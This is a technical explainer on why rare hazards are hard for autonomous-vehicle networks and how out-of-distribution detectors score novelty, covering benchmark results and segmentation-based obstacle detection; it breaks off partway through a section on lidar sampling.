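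If the tail is heavy, developers cannremove all the surprises beforehand. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a short post about the same argument, concludes that a car will therefore have to cope with novelty and detect when it has met a surprise.

### Rare examples in training

A rare hazard can be in the recordings and still have little effect on the network. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute this to how networks learn. Training software processes examples in batches. For each batch, it measures the network's errors, computes an average gradient, which indicates how to change each of the network's internal weights to reduce those errors, and adjusts the weights slightly. If one example in a million is dangerous and a batch holds 1,000 examples, 999 batches in 1,000 contain no danger. Those batches still change the weights, but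 the changes are mostly noise for learning to handle danger.

Liu and Feng measure the noise as the variance of the gradient. Under their assumptions, if a fraction ρ of the examples is dangerous, the variance is at least 1/ρ times as large when the software uses all examples as when it counts only the dangerous ones. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large. They describe the growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold drop in frequency.

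The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that dangerous examples have gradients of typical size. Liu and Feng consider the assumption about size most realistic at the start of training, when the weights are random. Later in training, dangerous examples probably produce larger errors than familiar ones, so the real penalty would be smaller than a factor of a million.

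Developers could train the network only on dangerous examples, but they would first have to find them, and crashes alone are not enough. Liu and Feng (2022) wrote in an earlier version of the paper that the network also needs near misses to learn how to avoid a crash. Developers can give rare classes more weight, but Liu and Feng report that such methods usually handle imbalances below a thousand to one, while those in driving often exceed a million to one. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because they record fewer dangerous moments.

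Liu and Feng, unlike Koopman, think the problem doesn't depend on the shape of the tail, because rarity in a complex environment is enough to cause it. The two arguments are compatible, and neither implies that progress must stop. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the independent figure from the IIHS is close to that, so Waymo's networks have evidently learned to handle many dangers that any one driver seldom meets.

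### What a sensor measures

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated only whether the control system was sending the valve power to open. When the power stopped, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

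The operators also had no instrument that measured the water level in the reactor core. They relied instead on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank. That level was high, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted.

The light and the tank level were proxies, quantities that normally change along with the one that matters. The plant had no sensor on the valve itself, so longer recordings would not have helped. Each time the valve closed properly and the light went out, operators had more reason to trust the light, and a neural network trained on the same signals would also have learned to rely on it.

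Different conditions can also produce the same reading. A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger, estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much red and infrared light the blood absorbs. Blood that carries carbon monoxide absorbs red light much as oxygen-rich blood does, so a patient with carbon monoxide poisoning can have a normal reading. If two conditions give identical readings, any program that receives only the reading must give the same answer for both. More data would show how often patients with normal readings have carbon monoxide poisoning, but not which patients have it. A laboratory test that measures more wavelengths can distinguish poisoned blood from oxygen-rich blood.

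In cars, too, adding a different kind of sensor can help where more recordings from the same sensor can't. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras, lidar and radar are all necessary, because cameras read signs and colours, lidar measures shape, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. The physics supports this, although mileage from a fleet with all three can't show how a camera-only fleet would have performed. Some dangers come from the car itself. The newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 serious Waymo crashes, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel that came off.

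### Labels and filters

People usually label recordings before a network learns from them, and their list of labels limits what the network can recognise. Koopman describes a system trained on data from dry days and wet days, which may treat a damp road after rain as entirely dry or entirely wet. Another million images with the same two labels would help the system distinguish dry roads from wet ones more accurately, but wouldn't create a category for damp. Networks can also learn patterns from unlabelled recordings, which makes them less dependent on the list of labels, but someone still has to decide which patterns should trigger braking.

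Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry safety standards also concentrate on reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards. They consider this a poor fit for driverless cars operating in an open world.

Filtering removes other information before anyone can label it. Lidar software commonly removes isolated points because most of them come from rain, snow or dust, but a thin cable across the road may also return only a few points. At high speed, many driver-assistance radars ignore stationary objects because bridges and signs would otherwise cause constant false alarms, so they may also ignore a stopped fire engine. People filter information in the same way. At Three Mile Island, a high temperature in the pipe downstream of the relief valve suggested that the valve was open, but the operators discounted it because the valve had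 been leaking for some time.

Storage limits also filter the data, because a car's sensors produce more than a company can keep. Engineers therefore write rules that save particular moments, such as hard braking. A car that drives smoothly past a danger it has not recognised may trigger none of these rules, and the recording that would have revealed the problem is lost.

### Simulation

Waymo agrees that nobody can find every edge case on the road, and offers simulation as part of the answer. Its engineers used to replay recorded drives, in which the surrounding traffic can't react when the simulated car brakes or swerves. Waymo now favours closed-loop simulation, in which other road users do react. It says that it simulates tens of billions of miles, and that this kind of simulation lets it discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them. Developers can also repeat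 a dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes, which they can't do on real roads. This directly addresses the shortage of dangerous examples in training.

A simulator that combines traffic, weather and road layouts at random can produce combinations that nobody wrote down, so Koopman's 2018 objection that simulation "only tests things you have thought of" is now a little too strong. But the simulator still builds those combinations from parts that its designers supplied or that a model learned from recordings. Waymo's example of a rare event is a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway, a hazard that any experienced driver could have listed.

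Probabilities estimated from simulation have a related weakness. In the method described in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), developers choose a distribution P₀ of traffic conditions and behaviour, and a measure of safety f, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle. They then estimate the probability that f falls below a danger threshold when the conditions come from P₀. The estimate may be accurate for P₀ but wrong for real roads, because it excludes any hazard missing from P₀, such as floods.

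Success in simulation also does not guarantee success on the road. Waymo knew the hazard of lane closures well and could simulate them as often as it liked, but its cars were entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn of 2026, months after an update meant to prevent it.

### Searching for rare cases

A company can also search its recordings for the few that are useful. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's idea of a shadow mode, in which software compares its decisions with the human driver's and picks out cases where they differ. They note that the literature gives no details. Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to look for undesirable driving in simulation and in the millions of miles its cars cover each week.

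Software that searches sensor data after a drive can tolerate far more false alarms than a warning system in a moving car. Suppose one mile in a million contains a dangerous surprise, and the search software catches nearly all of these but wrongly flags one ordinary mile in a thousand. In a week of 4 million miles, it would find about four surprises and raise about 4,000 false alarms. A team of reviewers could check them all, but a fleet that braked hard for each one would endanger the traffic behind it.

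The example assumes that nearly all the surprises are caught, which is doubtful. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) describes one obstacle to safety as the difficulty of finding corner cases without either missing many or flagging too much. Waymo has tuned the Critic to catch breaches of traffic law, unsafe moves and uncomfortable braking, so it can reveal an unforeseen cause if the result is a familiar kind of bad driving. It will probably miss a hazard that produces no such result. If the Critic and the driving software were trained on the same recordings, they may also miss the same hazards.

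Finding a failure doesn't guarantee a fix either, though it sometimes leads to one. Koopman's team discovered that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Adding examples of both could fill that gap. But Koopman also cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from systems that learn to drive end to end, from sensor data directly to steering. This explanation fits Waymo poorly because the company says it avoids a pure end-to-end design.

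### Sharing one car's experience

When a human driver learns from a close call, other drivers learn nothing, but a company can update every car in an automated fleet. In November 2025, Waymo installed its school-bus update on every affected car in twelve days. A large fleet also often encounters situations that are rare for any one person. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports Waymo's estimate that its mileage equals more than 300 human lifetimes of driving. Waymo argues that at that scale its cars regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, and that its low crash rate is good evidence that the cars have learned to handle such events.

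Sharing fixes across a fleet works well for surprises that recur. In Koopman's example with 100,000 types of surprise, each type recurs only once per 100 billion miles, so even a perfect fix that reached every car within a day would prevent almost nothing. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would still meet about four dangerous surprises every week, nearly all of them new. Much of what a car needs to know is also local. Cars trained in Phoenix may never have encountered Koopman's examples of chairs that residents leave in the street to reserve parking spaces, or students who run across a busy road from the bus just before lectures.

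Cars that run the same software also share its faults. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, while more than 4,000 Waymo cars in 15 cities run largely the same programs. On one day in May 2026, seven of them drove into coned-off lanes in the Bay Area.

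## How does a detector turn a network's outputs into a novelty score?

Most detectors compute their novelty score from the classifier's probabilities, logits or features. The classifier's confidence, meaning the probability of its top class, is an obvious basis for the score but an unreliable one, because it can be very high for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

### Why confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs

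A classifier converts logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. If the logits are z₁ to z_K, one for each of K classes, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

These probabilities always sum to one, so a network with the classes "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian" must divide all the probability among them, even if the image shows a kangaroo. Three equal logits would give each class a third, which would indicate doubt. But the exponential function turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability, and a lead of 5 over both other logits gives the top class 98.7%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network's average confidence was 91%.

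Confidence can even grow with distance from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

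Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a growing factor α eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves, because the network's linear regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each logit changes linearly with α, and the logit with the largest slope increases its lead over the others. For example, if two classes have logits of 0.3α and 0.2α, the lead is 1 and the confidence is 73% at α = 10, and the lead is 10 and the confidence is 99.995% at α = 100. The proof requires the classes to have different linear functions in that region, which is almost certain in a normally trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means that the network reaches the same confidence at a larger α.

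The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because a pixel has a maximum brightness, so α can't grow forever. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they scaled up noise images until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. Then they moved the pixel values back into the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the resulting images.

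### Confidence and energy

Despite these problems, low confidence is a useful warning sign. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for later methods. The novelty score is 1 − max p_k, which requires no retraining and almost no extra computation.

The score works better than the 91% figure suggests, because a detector only has to rank inputs. The digit network was usually even more confident about real digits than about noise, so the AUROC was 0.90. The AUROC was 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 network tested on photographs of scenes. The score did much worse on text that was closer to the training data. The AUROC was only 0.61 when a network trained to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles was tested on weblogs.

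Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which tends to be higher for familiar inputs. An input with logits (2, 0, 0) has a top probability of e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.787. An input with logits (12, 10, 10) has the same top probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

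E(x) = −T × ln(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

T is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. The logarithm of the summed exponentials (the log-sum-exp) is 2.24 for the first input and 12.24 for the second, so their energies are −2.24 and −12.24. Higher energy means a more unusual input, so the first input gets the higher novelty score. Softmax confidence cannot separate the two inputs, because its logarithm is the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp, which is −0.24 for both (2 − 2.24 and 12 − 12.24). The subtraction removes the difference that the energy score uses.

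In a real case from the same paper, a familiar CIFAR-10 picture and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six unfamiliar data sets, the energy score cut a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell for textures and house numbers, so much of the gain was at the threshold used for FPR@95.

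Liu and colleagues describe energy as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the input, so common inputs should have low energy. But the standard training loss for a classifier depends only on its softmax probabilities, which don't change if 10 is added to every logit. The loss therefore doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits, so energy tends to track how familiar an input is but isn't guaranteed to. An unfamiliar input also has low energy if it produces one very large logit.

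### Setting the threshold

Engineers can set the threshold without any unfamiliar examples. They hold back, say, 1,000 familiar images from training, compute each image's score, and sort the scores. To accept 95% of familiar images, they use the 950th lowest score as the threshold. If that score is an energy of −5, the input with energy −2.24 triggers an alarm and the one with −12.24 passes. Engineers hold these images back because training examples usually score as more familiar than new images of the same kind, so a threshold based on them would cause too many false alarms.

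With 1,000 independent images, the true acceptance rate will probably lie between about 93.5% and 96.5%. Stricter targets need more data. If engineers want only one false alarm per 1,000 familiar images, the threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two images in the set that score as most novel. Successive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them contain far less information than 1,000 frames from separate drives.

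The threshold controls only the rate of false alarms. How many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses depends on what those inputs are, and engineers can estimate this only for kinds they have collected. Many methods also have other adjustable settings. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that compares detectors under the same conditions, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier papers for choosing these settings on the same unfamiliar images they used for testing. OpenOOD uses separate images of different classes to choose the settings.

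### Distance from the training examples

Other detectors use the features instead of the logits and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. In a small image network such as ResNet-18, the features are 512 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space.

Ordinary distance is a poor measure in this space because some features vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run every training example through the finished network and compute the average features μ_c of each class c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. The novelty score of an input with features f(x)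 is its squared distance to the nearest class average:

M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Suppose a class has its average at (0, 0), and its two features vary independently with variances 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3²/4 = 2.25 from the average, so its distance is 1.5. The point (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 1.5²/0.25 = 9, so its distance is 3, twice that of (3, 0), even though it is only half as far away in ordinary distance. This happens because, when features vary independently, Mahalanobis distance measures the deviation in each feature in standard deviations, which here are 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second.

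The method takes little computation once the averages and the inverse of Σ are in memory. In an early test by Lee and colleagues, using a CIFAR-10 network and pictures of house numbers, the full method caught 96% of the unfamiliar images while accepting 95% of the familiar ones, compared with 32% for softmax confidence. The distance on its own caught only 55%. The rest of the gain came from combining distances from several layers of the network and slightly altering each input before measuring it.

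Lee's method did worse in later tests. On OpenOOD, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the basic version has an AUROC of 0.587 for near inputs. The version that combines layers has 0.463, which is worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues list Lee's paper among those that tuned their settings on test images, which may explain part of the drop.

The formula also assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that the features of every class failed a standard test of normality. With thousands of examples, such a test can reject normality because of even small departures, so the failure alone doesn't show how much the assumption hurts detection. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant, subtracts the distance to a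 single cloud fitted to all the training data, which reduces the weight of features that vary regardless of class. It performs much better than the original formula on OpenOOD.

Sun and colleagues drop the assumption about shape altogether. Their detector stores the features of the training examples, each list scaled to length one. For a new input, it computes the distances to all the stored points and sorts them, and the novelty score is the distance to the k-th nearest:

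r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖,

where z is the new input's scaled feature list and z₍k₎ is the k-th nearest stored one. They chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10. With k = 1, a single odd or mislabelled training image could make a strange input look familiar.

A large k can cause false alarms on objects that are rare in the training data. If the training set contains only 20 ambulances and k is 50, at least 30 of an ambulance's 50 nearest neighbours must be other things, so the detector may raise an alarm. This matters more for a car than for a benchmark with equal numbers of each class, because cars often encounter objects that had few training examples.

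On the same CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR@95 of 29%, against 38% for Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis results varied far more across the five unfamiliar data sets, from 6% on the easiest to 84% on the hardest, a collection of photographs of places. Both scores improved when Sun and colleagues trained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each class closer together. The nearest-neighbour average fell to 11%.

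A nearest-neighbour detector needs memory to store features from the training examples and time to search them. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has about 1.2 million training images. A ResNet-50 network produces 2,048 features for each, so at four bytes per number the store takes up about 10 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues report that fast search software keeps the speed close to that of other methods, but Zhang and colleagues list nearest neighbours among the methods that can make detection slower by orders of magnitude. The difference probably depends on the search software and the number of stored examples. Engineers can reduce that number by storing only a sample.

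### Combining features and logits

An input can have unusual features but ordinary logits, because the network's final layer uses only some directions in feature space. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) is designed to detect such inputs. It finds the main directions along which the training features vary, then splits a new input's features into a part that lies along those directions and a remainder r(x), which should be small for familiar inputs.

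ViM multiplies the length of the remainder by a constant a to put it on the same scale as the logits. The result serves as the logit of an extra, imaginary class that stands for "none of the above". The novelty score is the softmax probability of that class:

s(x) = exp(a‖r(x)‖) / (exp(a‖r(x)‖) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The earlier input with logits (12, 10, 10) counted as familiar under the energy score. In ViM, the extra class has a probability of 0.2% if the input's remainder is small and gives a virtual logit of 6, but 85% if the remainder is large and gives 14. Ranking inputs by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by the sum of a‖r(x)‖ and the energy at T = 1, so ViM adds a measure of unusual features to the energy score.

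Splitting the features requires a matrix calculation for each input, which takes little computation compared with running the network. The method is weakest on new inputs that resemble the training data. If a new breed of dog varies along the same main directions as the familiar breeds, the remainder is small and adds little to the novelty score.

### Several networks instead of one

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions usually agree on familiar inputs and may diverge on unfamiliar ones. The simplest score is the entropy of their averaged class probabilities, H(p̄) = −Σ p̄_k ln p̄_k, which is highest when all classes are equally likely.

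This entropy mixes two different situations. If two networks both give the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), the average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. If one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is the same. In the first case the image may simply be ambiguous, such as a blurred shape that could be a cyclist or a pedestrian. In the second, each network is confident and they contradict each other. To isolate the contradiction, a detector subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks:

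disagreement = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m),

where p_m is the prediction of network m. This gives 0 in the first case and 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37 in the second, so disagreement is usually the better novelty score.

Bayesian methods average a network's predictions over all possible sets of weights w, weighting each set by its probability given the training data D: p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so programs approximate it by averaging over a sample of weight sets. One approximation that needs little computation is to run the same network several times, with randomly chosen parts switched off each time.

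Five networks need about five times the computing power and memory of one, which is a serious drawback in a car. Disagreement between them can reveal an unfamiliar input despite the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved, because far from the training data each network may give high confidence to a different class. But networks trained on the same data can also all give the same wrong answer with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that such methods still measure uncertainty about the label rather than whether the input is unfamiliar.

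### Training with sample outliers

All the scores so far work with a network that has learned only from familiar data. Outlier exposure changes the training. Developers collect images that belong to none of the classes and train the network to give every class the same probability on them. The loss becomes

L = L_familiar + λ × average over outliers of (−(1/K) Σ ln p_k),

where L_familiar is the usual classification loss and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when every p_k equals 1/K. A detector can then use the ordinary softmax confidence, at no extra cost while the car is driving.

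The choice of outliers largely determines what the network learns. Hein and colleagues used noise images as outliers, with a slightly different penalty. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. On pictures of house numbers it fell from 80% to 33%. But training on noise hardly helped with images similar to the training data. On CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of objects resemble those in CIFAR-10, average confidence only fell from 76.4% to 76.1%. Accuracy on familiar images stayed the same.

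Training on realistic outliers works better. Liu and colleagues took outliers from a large collection of small web photographs and trained the network to assign high energy to these photographs and low energy to familiar images. The average FPR@95 fell from 33% to about 3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure.

Such results are hard to apply to driving. On OpenOOD, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, outlier exposure raised the AUROC for near inputs from 0.803 to 0.883, but Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to training outliers that resembled one of the test sets. For far inputs, outlier exposure did worse than several methods that used no outliers. A developer can collect photographs of foreseeable hazards, such as kangaroos and fallen ladders, but not of hazards that nobody thought of.

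### Rebuilding the input and modelling its probability

Some detectors don't depend on a classifier. A reconstruction detector uses a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images. The novelty score is the difference between the original x and the rebuilt version x̂, for example ‖x − x̂‖². A network that has learned to rebuild only streets should rebuild a kangaroo badly. Lu and colleagues describe newer versions that hide parts of an image and fill them in, or use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it step by step.

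The compression has to be strong enough that the network can't copy unfamiliar images accurately, but weak enough that it still rebuilds familiar ones well. Diffusion models are slow because they run a large network many times for each image.

A density model estimates the probability density p(x) of an input and uses −ln p(x) as the novelty score. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such models gave unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones, even though modeling the training distribution itself seems closest to the definition of out of distribution. One likely reason is that smooth, simple images are easy to predict pixel by pixel, whatever they show. OpenOOD leaves density models out of its comparison. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues considered them generally less competitive than detectors based on classifiers, and knew of none shown to work at ImageNet scale.

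### Does any method win consistently?

OpenOOD tests about 40 methods with the same networks and data. The following AUROC values come from its 2023 paper, and an online leaderboard accepts newer entries. Two further methods, ReAct and ASH, modify the features before computing a score. ReAct caps unusually large values, and ASH removes most of the small ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
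|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
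| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested |

No method is best in every test. ASH has the best results in the table on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour method does better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 but worse on near inputs for ImageNet-1K. Even the best figure for those near inputs is 0.782, which means that the familiar image gets the higher novelty score in more than one pair out of five.

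The figures for near inputs on ImageNet-1K are low partly because of how Zhang and colleagues defined "near". ImageNet-1K has 1,000 varied classes, and they found it hard to decide by content which test sets were near, so they sorted them by how difficult they were for detectors. They sorted the CIFAR-10 test sets by content, and near inputs were still harder than far ones for every method in the table.

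Rankings also depend on the network. ASH and ReAct did much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet with a transformer network, whereas relative Mahalanobis distance worked better with transformers. Changes to training can matter as much as the choice of score. Training with AugMix, which mixes distorted versions of each image, raised ASH's result for near inputs on ImageNet-1K from 0.782 to 0.822.

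More recent work hasn't produced a clear winner either. In 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that softmax confidence, the oldest of these scores, still tends to match the best methods, even on more sophisticated benchmarks. It also takes almost no extra computation, so an engineer has little reason to accept a slower method without first comparing the two on the car's network and the kinds of input the car will meet.

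The most worrying result for a car is that most detectors do worse under covariate shift, when familiar classes change in appearance. Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-1K test with blurred, corrupted and artistic versions of the familiar classes, and counted these as familiar. The AUROC of softmax confidence for near inputs fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other methods also lost more than 0.10. Many detectors evidently respond to a change in appearance much as they respond to a new kind of object, so a car that used one might raise as many alarms at pedestrians in fog as at kangaroos.

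## How are unknown objects and conditions found in camera, lidar and radar data?

A moving car's software has to locate unfamiliar objects quickly. A single novelty score for a whole image gives no location, so a mattress on the verge and a mattress in the lane could produce the same alarm. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), the car travels three metres during a delay of 100 milliseconds. The software also has to distinguish an unfamiliar scene from a dirty or broken sensor, because an unfamiliar scene may call for braking and a dirty lens for cleaning.

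### A score for every pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel of an image. Road researchers usually train these networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 classes. The simplest way to find unknown objects is to compute an ordinary novelty score, such as one minus the softmax confidence, for each pixel. A box on the road should then appear as a patch of high scores.

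Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a detector scores every pixel. A 2048 by 1024 image has about 2.1 million pixels, so if 1% of the ordinary pixels score above the threshold, about 21,000 are false alarms. A small box in the distance may cover only a few hundred pixels.

Many false alarms lie along the boundaries between objects. If the network gives a pixel at the kerb a 50% probability of being road and 48% of being pavement, its low confidence makes the pixel look unfamiliar, although the pixel almost certainly shows one of two familiar things. *From Pixel to Mask*, a survey by Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), describes Standardized Max Logits, a method that addresses this problem. It takes each pixel's largest logit, adjusts it for the typical values of the predicted class, corrects the scores along boundaries, and smooths the result. The correction uses scores from pixels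 further from the boundary, so it could also erase a thin or distant obstacle made up almost entirely of boundary pixels.

Another group of methods rebuilds the image with a generator network, using only the segmentation network's map of class labels. If the segmentation network has labelled a box "road", the generator puts road there, and the box shows up as a difference between the two images. But a generated car may also differ in colour from the real one, so newer versions compare learned features instead of raw pixels. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, consider these methods hard to run in real time, because the computer has to segment the image, generate a new one and compare the two.

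### From pixels to masks

Pixel scores often break an object into fragments, with half a crate marked as unknown and the other half as road. A network design called Mask2Former works with whole regions instead. It proposes a set of masks, which are soft outlines of regions, and gives each mask a probability for every known class. The support for class k at a given pixel is

q_k = Σ p_i(k) × m_i, summed over all masks i,

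where m_i is how strongly mask i covers the pixel, from 0 to 1, and p_i(k) is the probability that the mask shows class k.

RbA, short for "rejected by all", turns this support into a novelty score, −Σ tanh(q_k), where the sum runs over the known classes. The tanh function keeps each class's contribution below 1. In the middle of the road, one mask gives full support to "road", so the score is −tanh(1) = −0.76. At the kerb, the road and pavement masks might each give support of 0.5, for a score of −0.92. On an unknown box, the known classes might have support of only 0.10 and 0.05, for a score of −0.15. The box has by far the highest score, and the kerb no longer causes a false alarm because the score adds up support from all classes.

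The best version of RbA also uses outlier exposure. Its developers paste objects from other image collections into street scenes and train the network to give them low support. When Shoeb and colleagues tried this, the network's accuracy on familiar classes fell by 2.5 percentage points. They also consider RbA and two related methods impractical for real-time use in a car because they use a network with about 200 million parameters.

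### How well do these methods find obstacles on the road?

LostAndFound, from 2016, was the first data set made to test the detection of small road obstacles. It shows 37 types of obstacle in 13 street settings. Researchers now mostly use a filtered version that leaves out objects from the Cityscapes classes and has 1,043 test images and 1,709 obstacles. The camera, lighting and location resemble those of Cityscapes.

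SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, has two tracks. The obstacle track contains 327 test images with 388 appearances of 31 different obstacles on the road, some at night or in snow. The anomaly track has 100 images with strange objects anywhere in the scene, including animals.

Both benchmarks use average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and AP averages it over thresholds that catch more and more of those pixels. A second measure, called FPR95 in segmentation papers, is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unknown ones. It measures false alarms, whereas FPR@95 for image classifiers usually measures missed warnings. The F1 score applies to whole objects and combines the share of obstacles found with the share of alarms that are correct. The figures below are percentages from Shoeb and colleagues.

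| Method | Obstacle track: AP | False alarms | F1 | LostAndFound: AP | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.3 |
| Ensemble | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 82.0 | 2.7 |
| RbA with outliers | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |
| UEM | 94.4 | 0.10 | 43.3 | 81.0 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 0.30 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
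| LR | 92.0 | 0.20 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100 | 72.6 |

PixOOD compares the features of small image patches with those of the known classes and needs no outliers for training. UEM and LR compare how likely a region is under a model of outliers and under a model of familiar classes. LR does this for whole segments, which explains its high F1 scores and probably also its 100% false-alarm rate on LostAndFound. If LR never outlines an obstacle, it gets no useful score, and catching 95% of the unknown pixels then requires flagging every pixel.

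The best recent methods differ only slightly. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists a highest AP of 95.3% and a lowest false-alarm rate of 0.05% on the obstacle track, from two different methods. The paper's own method has the highest AP on the anomaly track, 96.6%, with 2.5% false alarms. *LARAD* lists an AP of only 91.8% for RbA on the obstacle track, perhaps because it used a different version's result, so a gap of one or two points between methods means little.

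Earlier methods mostly look for unfamiliar textures, so they can miss a familiar object in a dangerous place, such as a traffic cone in the lane. To address this weakness with LARAD, Mu and colleagues moved roadside objects into the road in over 6,000 training images, so that the network had to learn from position instead of texture. The method does less well on small, isolated obstacles. On another version of LostAndFound, its AP is 77.8%, compared with 93.6% for PixOOD.

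These scores are limited evidence of how well detectors would work in real driving. Researchers placed many of the obstacles themselves, and Shoeb and colleagues note that safety rules keep the recorded scenes simple, with little occlusion or movement. The obstacle track and LostAndFound also score only the road area. In a car, another network would first have to identify that area, and it could make mistakes.

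When computing object scores, both benchmarks discard predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, which hides scattered false alarms but can also remove a correctly detected small obstacle. SegmentMeIfYouCan also uses the correct answers to choose the threshold for its object scores, and engineers don't have those answers for obstacles they have never seen. Shoeb and colleagues regard the benchmarks as saturated and call for new ones with moving scenes and several sensors.

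### What lidar and radar physically miss

Lidar measures distance directly, but it samples the scene sparsely. Suppose a lidar spreads 128 beams evenly over a vertical angle of 45 degrees. Neighbouring beams are then about 0.35 degrees apart, or 31 centimetres at 50 metres. A brick lying on the road could fall between two beams and produce no reading until the car is closer.

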